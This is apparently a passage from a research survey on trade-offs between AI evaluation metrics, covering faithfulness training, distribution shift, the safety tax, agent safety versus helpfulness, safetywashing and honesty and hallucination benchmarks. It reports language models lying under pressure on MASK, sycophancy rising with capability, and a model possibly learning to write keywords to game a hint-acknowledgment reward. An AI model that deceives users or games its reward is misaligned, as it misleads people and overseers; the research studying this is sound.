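Most of these studies train on one measure of faithfulness in the hope that other measures will also improve. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question and scored them on one measure. Then they trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring one (SFT) or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one (DPO). They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

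Four of the measures alter the written reasoning by, respectively, cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. When a model was trained on one of these measures and scored on another, the score improved in 45 of 72 cases on the first set of questions and in 51 of 72 on the second. About half would have improved by chance if training on one measure had no effect on the others, so the benefit carried over only weakly.

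Some of these measures require opposite responses to a change in the reasoning. A faithful model should become less sure of its answer when a mistake is inserted, but should give the same answer when the reasoning is paraphrased. A model that reacts to any change in its reasoning will do well on the first test and badly on the second, and a model that ignores its reasoning will do the reverse. Sun and colleagues found that gains on one of these tests did not reliably carry over to the other.

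A different kind of measure was a more dependable training target. It checks whether the model's answer changes after its weights are altered to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. Training on this measure improved results on the tests that look only at the text in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on the other. Training on the cutting test improved the unlearning measure about two thirds as much as training on that measure directly on the first set of questions, but only 23% as much on the second.

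The last row of the table from Sivakumaran and colleagues clearly shows that the winner can depend on the measure. Rewarding the model for acknowledging hints raised its acknowledgment rate from 65.9% to 78.4%, by far the highest of any method, but that model also had the lowest accuracy, the lowest mistake score and a tie for the lowest cutting score. The researchers detected acknowledgments by searching the text for particular words, so the model may have learned mainly to write those words. Training data can also make the measures disagree. When the researchers ran their two-stage method on questions from one of the test sets, the model acknowledged hints less often on that set than the original model did (61.3% compared with 63.0%), while its cutting score rose slightly, from 0.284 to 0.292.

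A measure can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the distilled model in 54.3%. Three of the study's measures gave the same order. A fourth records how much the answer probabilities shift when the model is blocked from using its reasoning as it answers. On that measure, the distilled model scored higher by a statistically significant margin.

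## Experiments on robustness and on refusing harmful requests

Some of the clearest early evidence of opposite rankings comes from image classifiers that did well on familiar data but badly on data from a new source. Similar experiments on language models compare accuracy with how often a model helps with harmful requests.

### Familiar and shifted images

Developers usually build an image classifier by adapting a network that someone has already trained on a large collection of images. They can update every weight (full fine-tuning), or they can train only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label, and freeze the rest. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten tests in which the test data differed from the training data. In one test, networks trained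 to classify satellite photographs of North America had to classify satellite photographs of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than last-layer training on data similar to the training data, but 6.9 points lower on shifted data. Last-layer training did better on eight of the ten shifted tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original datasets closely, so there was little shift.

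A small example shows how full fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose the correct output is 20*x*<sub>1</sub> + 20*x*<sub>2</sub>, but *x*<sub>2</sub> is zero in every training example. The pretrained network computes a single feature, 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the last layer multiplies it by a number *v* that starts at zero. Training only the last layer raises *v* to 20/3, which gives the correct output for every input.

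Full fine-tuning changes the feature and *v* together. With very small steps, it ends with *v* at 4 and the feature at 5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>. The coefficient of *x*<sub>2</sub> stays at 3 because the training examples contain no information about it. The output is 20*x*<sub>1</sub> + 12*x*<sub>2</sub>, which fits the training data perfectly but is 40% too low for an input that has only *x*<sub>2</sub>. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they proved that it occurs in a broad class of linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Full fine-tuning still does better on familiar data because it can correct flaws in the pretrained features.

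The two-stage method avoids most of the distortion by finding a good last layer before changing the rest of the network. In the example, the second stage would start with no error to correct, so the feature would not change. On one of the real datasets, the two-stage method moved the network's features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on the shifted test data, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy there, compared with 67.1% for last-layer training, so training for too long does not fully explain why it did worse. The two-stage method did not remove the conflict on every dataset. On the satellite photographs, it was less accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar data (51.8% compared with 56.5%) but more accurate on shifted data (36.8% compared with 32.0%).

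### Choosing checkpoints by familiar accuracy

In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on familiar data, as is common. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found that this practice can discard the checkpoints that do best on shifted data. Its main example was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, in which the shifted images come from a different hospital. The team retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks many times each, varying the random seed and the length of training. For nearly every network, the versions that scored higher on familiar images tended to score lower on the shifted ones.

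The differences in familiar accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra term that pushed them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy. Accuracy on familiar and shifted images rose together up to a point, after which further gains on familiar images came with losses on shifted ones. This can happen when a pattern predicts the label in one place but misleads in another. For example, a classifier that uses the background to recognize an animal will fail where the animal lives in different surroundings. The weak features in the robustness theorem of Tsipras and colleagues mislead a classifier in a similar way, except that an attacker causes the shift.

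Earlier large surveys had not found an inverse relationship. Teney and colleagues showed how a survey could miss one. When they plotted their own results in the usual way, with every network on one chart and all trained for the same length of time, the differences between networks hid the inverse relationship within each network.

They also found inverse relationships, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. On two of these, the checkpoints with the highest accuracy on familiar data clearly differed from the same runs' checkpoints with the highest accuracy on shifted data. Noise may explain some of that difference, because picking the highest of many noisy scores would select different checkpoints even if the two measures didn't conflict. The pattern across whole training runs on Camelyon17 is stronger evidence of a conflict. A developer also needs some shifted data to find the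 checkpoint that does best on it, and may not have any.

The updated version of Teney and colleagues' paper describes later work that found more varied relationships than the straight upward line of earlier surveys. Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings and saw more varied patterns. Ramé and colleagues published bell-shaped curves, in which accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on familiar data and then falls. Liang and colleagues studied datasets in which the mix of subgroups changes, and found a turning point between a negative and a positive relationship. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore often a useful guide to robustness, but it can stop being useful when comparing the most accurate models.

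### Improving one property at a time

In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained classifiers to identify gender in four sets of face images, using methods meant to improve fairness, privacy, explainability or robustness. They then measured how each method affected the other properties.

| Training method | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
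| Local gradient alignment | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| Fairness training | Fairness, for the most biased models only | Explainability, robustness, and fairness in other models |
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide whether a particular person's data was included. It reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some of these experiments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Data augmentation, which trains the network on modified versions of its training images, had the fewest side effects.

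Differential privacy and data augmentation therefore rank in opposite orders on privacy and accuracy. Data augmentation is better than ordinary training on both robustness and accuracy. Stanford HAI concludes from this and similar studies that improving one property tends to worsen another. That is true of privacy and fairness here, but the trade-off depends on the method, since data augmentation improved three of the five measured properties together.

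### Reasoning lost to safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on written reasoning. They fine-tuned it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version, DirectRefusal, and a long chain of reasoning in the other, SafeChain. The next table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

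| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The four models rank in opposite orders on accuracy and safety, so Kendall's tau is −1. The accuracy order is the same on each of the three tests. Reasoning training made the model more accurate and more harmful, and both kinds of safety training partly or fully reversed these changes. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

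DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than it had been before any reasoning training, probably because the short, fixed thoughts taught it to stop reasoning on mathematics as well. The type of safety data also mattered in two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. SafeChain lowered a distilled DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a science test, by only one point, or about two of its 198 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the model already produced. SafeChain was a bad choice for the third model, LIMO, because it lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%, a difference that could be chance.

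The experiment used one automated judge, so it does not show whether another judge would rank the models in the same order. It also did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax formally. If *J* is a model's average score on reasoning problems, then

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}})$$

Their method trains on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it calculates one direction of change that would improve safety, *g<sub>s</sub>*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g<sub>r</sub>*. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety direction that works against reasoning:

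$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if *g<sub>r</sub>* is (1, 0) and *g<sub>s</sub>* is (−3, 4), the corrected safety direction is (0, 4), which no longer reduces reasoning ability and keeps four fifths of its original length. On models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals than with rival methods, without a loss of general reasoning ability.

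The mathematical guarantee is exact only for very small steps. The definition can also miss harm from safety training, because the method includes reasoning training. If reasoning training alone would have raised a model's score by five points, but the combined training raised it by two, the tax is zero by this definition even though safety training reduced the gain by three points. Another approach is to freeze the weights most important for reasoning during safety training, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes in a survey of such fixes.

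Reasoning training may not have to damage safety. The s1.1-32B model learned to reason through SFT. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models trained this way with models trained by RLVR on mathematics or programming. SFT made models more harmful, whereas RLVR improved reasoning and left safety about the same or better on five sets of harmful prompts. The safety and capability metrics therefore did not rank the RLVR models and their starting models in opposite orders.

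Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Ideal RLVR makes each possible line of reasoning more likely by a factor that depends on its chance of success *g*, while a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model close to where it started. If *s* is the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a safe response, then

$$|\text{change in safety}| \;\le\; \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

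If success and safety are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety does not change. But the theorem treats each prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights handle mathematics problems and harmful requests, so training on one can change the response to the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on school mathematics problems and stopped early, so heavier training might do more damage.

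### Comparing safety at a fixed capability goal

Training a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. Comparisons of these methods often set the length and strength of training arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first fix a capability goal, such as the best accuracy on the task, and then compare safety.

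They compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with SafeLoRA, which starts from the result of LoRA and adjusts changes that stray too far from the directions in which the developer's original alignment training moved the model. They tested both methods on four small models and four tasks, giving 16 comparisons. They reported only the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, but both the most accurate and the safest for SafeLoRA. This choice of checkpoint matters, as a count of the results in their table shows.

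| SafeLoRA checkpoint | Opposite rankings | SafeLoRA better on both | LoRA better on both | Equal accuracy, SafeLoRA safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Safest | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint doubled the number of opposite rankings. On school mathematics, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy and responded harmfully to 6.9% of unsafe prompts. The trade-off looks severe with the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint, which had 49.7% accuracy and a 2.5% harmful rate. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint had 67.8% accuracy and a 3.2% harmful rate, so it kept most of the safety gain and lost less than one point of accuracy. Some of the other differences are too small to matter, such as harmful rates of 17.14% and 17.12% in one comparison.

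The results also depended on the model. On school mathematics, SafeLoRA ranked above LoRA on both metrics for both Qwen models when the researchers used SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint. On a set of science questions, LoRA ranked higher on both metrics for the larger Qwen model, whichever SafeLoRA checkpoint they used.

Some apparent safety failures were errors by the automated judge, Llama Guard. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes replied to harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This mislabeling probably explains much of the drop in a Qwen model's harmful rate from 48.7% to 5.8% with SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA seems to have helped the model write coherent text, which Llama Guard scored as safer.

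Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a second judge, which checks whether a model complies with a request instead of whether its response is harmful. As they trained the smallest Llama model on general instructions, the harmful rate fell but the compliance rate rose, so the two judges disagreed about whether the later checkpoints were safer. Conclusions could also depend on the choice of prompts. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The comparison of LoRA and SafeLoRA used only Llama Guard, so those rankings might change under the second judge.

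### Agents trained for safety and helpfulness

An agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, can cause harm even when the user's request is legitimate. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not say by how much. Before safety training, one agent guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked for the dose.

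A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The attempt that completed the task with a made-up dose got 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while the one that asked a question got 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Part of the conflict between the metrics therefore comes from the scoring rule, which gives full marks for helpfulness even when the dose is made up.

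Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using pairs of attempts that differed in safety, helpfulness or the average of the two. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each produced training data and then scored the models trained on the other's data. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four models, for the setting that allowed larger changes.

| Training | Helpfulness (Qwen) | Safety (Qwen) | Helpfulness (GPT-5 mini) | Safety (GPT-5 mini) |
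|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 1.57 | 2.02 | 1.13 |
| Helpfulness | 2.41 | 1.82 | 2.02 | 1.14 |
| Safety | 1.42 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.65 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.54 | 2.39 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Both together | 1.51 | 2.49 | 1.83 | 1.78 |

Under both judges, training for safety scored higher on safety, and training for helpfulness scored higher on helpfulness. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness had a strong negative correlation (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.77). Training on both together showed the same tradeoff.

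Plaut's main finding is that safety training mostly survived later training for helpfulness. To measure this, he compared the final model with models trained only for safety or only for helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(\text{both in turn}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

A value of 1 means that the second stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means that it undid the first stage completely. The average was 0.84. Later safety training preserved much less of the helpfulness, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 in the two main settings.

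A less reassuring explanation is that most of the safety gains may have survived the second stage of training because that stage was weak. In the table, helpfulness training on its own did not make the models more helpful, according to either judge. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. It did raise helpfulness somewhat in models that had already had safety training.

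Based on the averages in the table, the apparent persistence also varied with the judge, from about 1 under Qwen to 0.72 under GPT-5 mini. Adding helpfulness training after safety training slightly improved both metrics under Qwen, but under GPT-5 mini it improved helpfulness and clearly reduced safety. The two judges scored different trained models, so the training data may explain some of this difference.

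The comparison is cleaner for the untrained models, because both judges scored the same attempts. Qwen rated GPT-4.1 slightly safer than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (1.77 vs. 1.67), but GPT-5 mini rated it less safe (1.34 vs. 1.72). Changing the judge can therefore reverse a safety ranking even when the models' behavior stays the same.

The tasks allow an agent to get full marks on both metrics if it uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts, and GPT-5.1 scored well on both. The combined training may have failed to teach this strategy partly because it used far fewer examples, about 2,100 to 3,600 pairs compared with more than 10,000 for training on each goal alone.

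### Reasoning modes and training stages

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used two families of open models to study when reasoning makes models less safe. Users of Qwen3 can switch written reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. At all four sizes tested, switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

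| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference at 8 billion parameters could be chance. With reasoning on, a second judge also found more compliance with harmful requests at every size, and a third gave worse safety grades at the three larger sizes. The direction of the effect therefore did not depend on the judge. However, this experiment compares reasoning on with reasoning off, not two training methods.

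OLMo 3 allows a closer look at training because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. Its Instruct and Think versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, but Think produces longer reasoning. The final Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, and the final Instruct model to 3.9%. On AILuminate, another set of harmful prompts, the figures were 15.3% and 9.8%. The two versions had different training data and goals, so reasoning training may not be the cause of these differences.

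Safety did not improve steadily during training. SFT reduced the Instruct model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase. For the Think model, which stage looked safer depended on the prompts. The final checkpoint had a lower unsafe rate than the SFT checkpoint on SORRY-Bench (7.6% vs. 8.9%) but a higher one on AILuminate (15.3% vs. 13.8%). These comparisons cover only safety, so they do not show whether accuracy would rank the stages differently.

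Latif and colleagues measured both safety and accuracy when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Their method, ESPG, creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses for safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights toward the better copies. It also pulls the weights back toward their starting values. They compared ESPG with GRPO and with a version of ESPG without this pull.

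| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| ESPG without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG was better than GRPO on both metrics. Compared with the original, it cut unsafe responses by more than a third and solved one fewer problem. The pull toward the starting weights seems to have helped safety, since the two ESPG versions differed by more than chance would easily explain.

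ESPG's advantage over GRPO is less certain. GRPO used 1,000 different prompts and ESPG only 30, but ESPG generated almost five times as many responses during training. Each method was trained only once. In two further tests, the models always produced the most likely next word. GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other, although the recorded settings were the same. ESPG remained safer than the version without the pull in both tests. The same Claude model supplied the training rewards and judged the main results, and Latif and colleagues say their checks with other judges do not independently confirm ESPG's improvement over the original model.

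## Comparisons across released models

The experiments in the previous sections changed part of a model's training and measured the effect. A cheaper approach is to score many finished models on both a capability metric and a safety-relevant metric, and see whether the scores rise together. This also works for large commercial models that outside researchers cannot retrain.

Such studies often report Spearman's rank correlation. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s ranks on the two metrics, then for *n* models without ties

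$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation between two scores, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Even when it is high, the scores can rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this happens for about one pair in five at a correlation of 0.8 and about three pairs in four at −0.67.

A correlation across released models cannot show which training method caused a difference in scores, because the models differ in data, size and training all at once. The invented scores below are for models from two developers, each of which released three versions of a model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

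| Model | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Light | 50% | 60% |
| X2 | Medium | 55% | 55% |
| X3 | Heavy | 60% | 50% |
| Y1 | Light | 70% | 80% |
| Y2 | Medium | 75% | 75% |
| Y3 | Heavy | 80% | 70% |

Across all six models, the correlation between accuracy and honesty is 0.54, so the more accurate models tend to be more honest. Within each family it is −1, because more reinforcement learning raised accuracy and lowered honesty. The overall correlation is positive only because developer Y's models are better on both metrics, perhaps because of better data. A developer who took the overall correlation as evidence that heavier training is harmless would be wrong. Teney and colleagues studied a real case in cancer images, where differences between networks hid an inverse relationship within each network.

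### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the broadest comparison of this kind. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

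$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here *B<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s standardized score on benchmark *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is its weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve sets of scores. The researchers then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

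| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on human oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attack text | −0.28 |
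| TAP | Resists attacks that another model writes and refines | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. That figure is a little low as a standard, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so correlates more strongly with other scores. Based on the 71% figure, a typical capability benchmark should have a correlation of about 0.84 with the combined score. TruthfulQA and ETHICS come close to that, so across these models they behave almost like two more capability tests.

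The researchers treat any correlation below 0.40 as low, which groups negative correlations with those near zero, even though the difference matters when choosing between training methods. With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the GCG result is not good evidence of a conflict. The sycophancy result is much stronger evidence: the more capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear. The WMDP result is true almost by definition, because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scale reversed.

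Whether calibration tracks accuracy depends on how calibration is measured. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, even if calibration is perfect. For a perfectly calibrated model that reports the same confidence on every answer, the score is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The study also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which fits OpenAI's finding that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated.

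Accuracy and robustness were also positively correlated in one comparison and negatively correlated in another. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs. Among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy under deliberate attack. The second group is a fairer test of the conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues, because every model in it was trained to resist attacks.

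Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly measure general capability. A developer could therefore score higher on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that the creators of a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than capability alone would explain.

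A high correlation may also arise because a safety technique works better in more capable models, or because the developers with the most computing power also put the most work into safety. In the same paper, Ren and colleagues say that researchers should value techniques that make safety improve with scale, because the problem then shrinks as models improve, which frees researchers to work on something else. So a benchmark might start to correlate with capability because the field had solved the problem it measures, and discarding the benchmark would hide that success.

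A controlled experiment can help separate these explanations. If a new training step raises the safety score while capability stays the same, the benchmark must be measuring something besides capability. The correlation between safety and capability scores also depends on which models are in the sample. On TruthfulQA, larger models initially did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but later models that were even larger did better.

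Given these results, a higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a training method improved safety as well as capability, because that score usually rises with capability anyway. Lower sycophancy in a more capable model would be much better evidence.

### Larger models and honesty

MASK, the honesty benchmark described in the first section, was partly a response to this problem. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty tests only measure accuracy. MASK scores honesty and accuracy separately, using another language model to extract the tested model's statement and belief from its replies. A model is accurate but dishonest if it gives the correct US poverty rate for 2020, 11.4%, when asked neutrally, but writes 5% in a press release.

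Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how MASK counts lies. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the researchers conclude that it has no belief about the claim and don't count its statement as a lie. They found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has a belief about 60% of the claims and a large one about 90%, and each contradicts its belief 40% of the time. The small model then lies on 24% of the claims and the large one on 36%, so their honesty scores are 76% and 64%, although they are equally inclined to lie. This doesn't affect the finding that leading models lie often under pressure.

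Ren and colleagues tested two ways to increase honesty in two older models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points in the smaller model and 8.8 in the larger. The second method trained a small set of added weights to push the network's internal activity in an honest direction, which the researchers found by running the same text with a prompt for honesty and a prompt for dishonesty and recording the difference in activity. This raised the scores by 6.6 points in the smaller model and 13.1 in the larger. Both models still lied in some cases. OpenAI's controlled experiment with trait training is better evidence that honesty need not reduce capability.

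Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private questions. Scale AI last updated it in September 2025, so it has no scores for 2026 models. The table gives a selection of the scores.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4% |
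| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

Every Claude model in this table scores above every model from another developer. This suggests that a developer's post-training choices matter more for honesty than model size does. Switching on reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about ten points. Opus 4, the larger of Anthropic's two Claude 4 models, scored lower than Sonnet 4.

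The scores are less precise than Scale AI's margins of error suggest. Those margins are only one or two points for many models, but with 500 questions, sampling error alone gives a margin of about four points for a score near 60%. Evasive replies and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases and do not count as lies. If that share holds for Claude Sonnet 4, it openly stated what it believed in about 60% to 70% of cases, not 95%.

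### Accuracy and hallucination

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built *AA-Omniscience* to measure factual knowledge and guessing together. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model cannot search the web, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). From these counts the researchers calculate three scores:

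$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But the article also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and under that definition the two figures could not add up to more than 100%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

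Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates for 26 models, from 22% for Grok 4.20 Beta to 94% for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, but it doesn't report their accuracy. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3 Flash third for accuracy in March 2026, with 54%, but the model has the second-worst hallucination rate in Stanford HAI's list, 92%.

The next table shows six models for which both figures are available or can be calculated. The last two columns are calculated from the first two or from the index, and the final column ignores partially correct answers.

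| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Right answers, share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 92% | 42% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

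In 11 of the 14 pairs of models that differ in accuracy, the more accurate model also has the higher hallucination rate. This is not an estimate for models in general, because the sources often mention these models for being extreme. The count also depends on the error measure. If wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, it falls to eight, with one near-tie.

The choice of metric changes whether Claude 4.5 Haiku or Gemini 3 Flash looks more reliable. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of Flash's, and it makes about half as many false statements over the whole test. But when Haiku does answer, it is right only 42% of the time, compared with 56% for Flash.

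A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it hardly answers anything. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its index of zero would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could probably answer few of the questions correctly.

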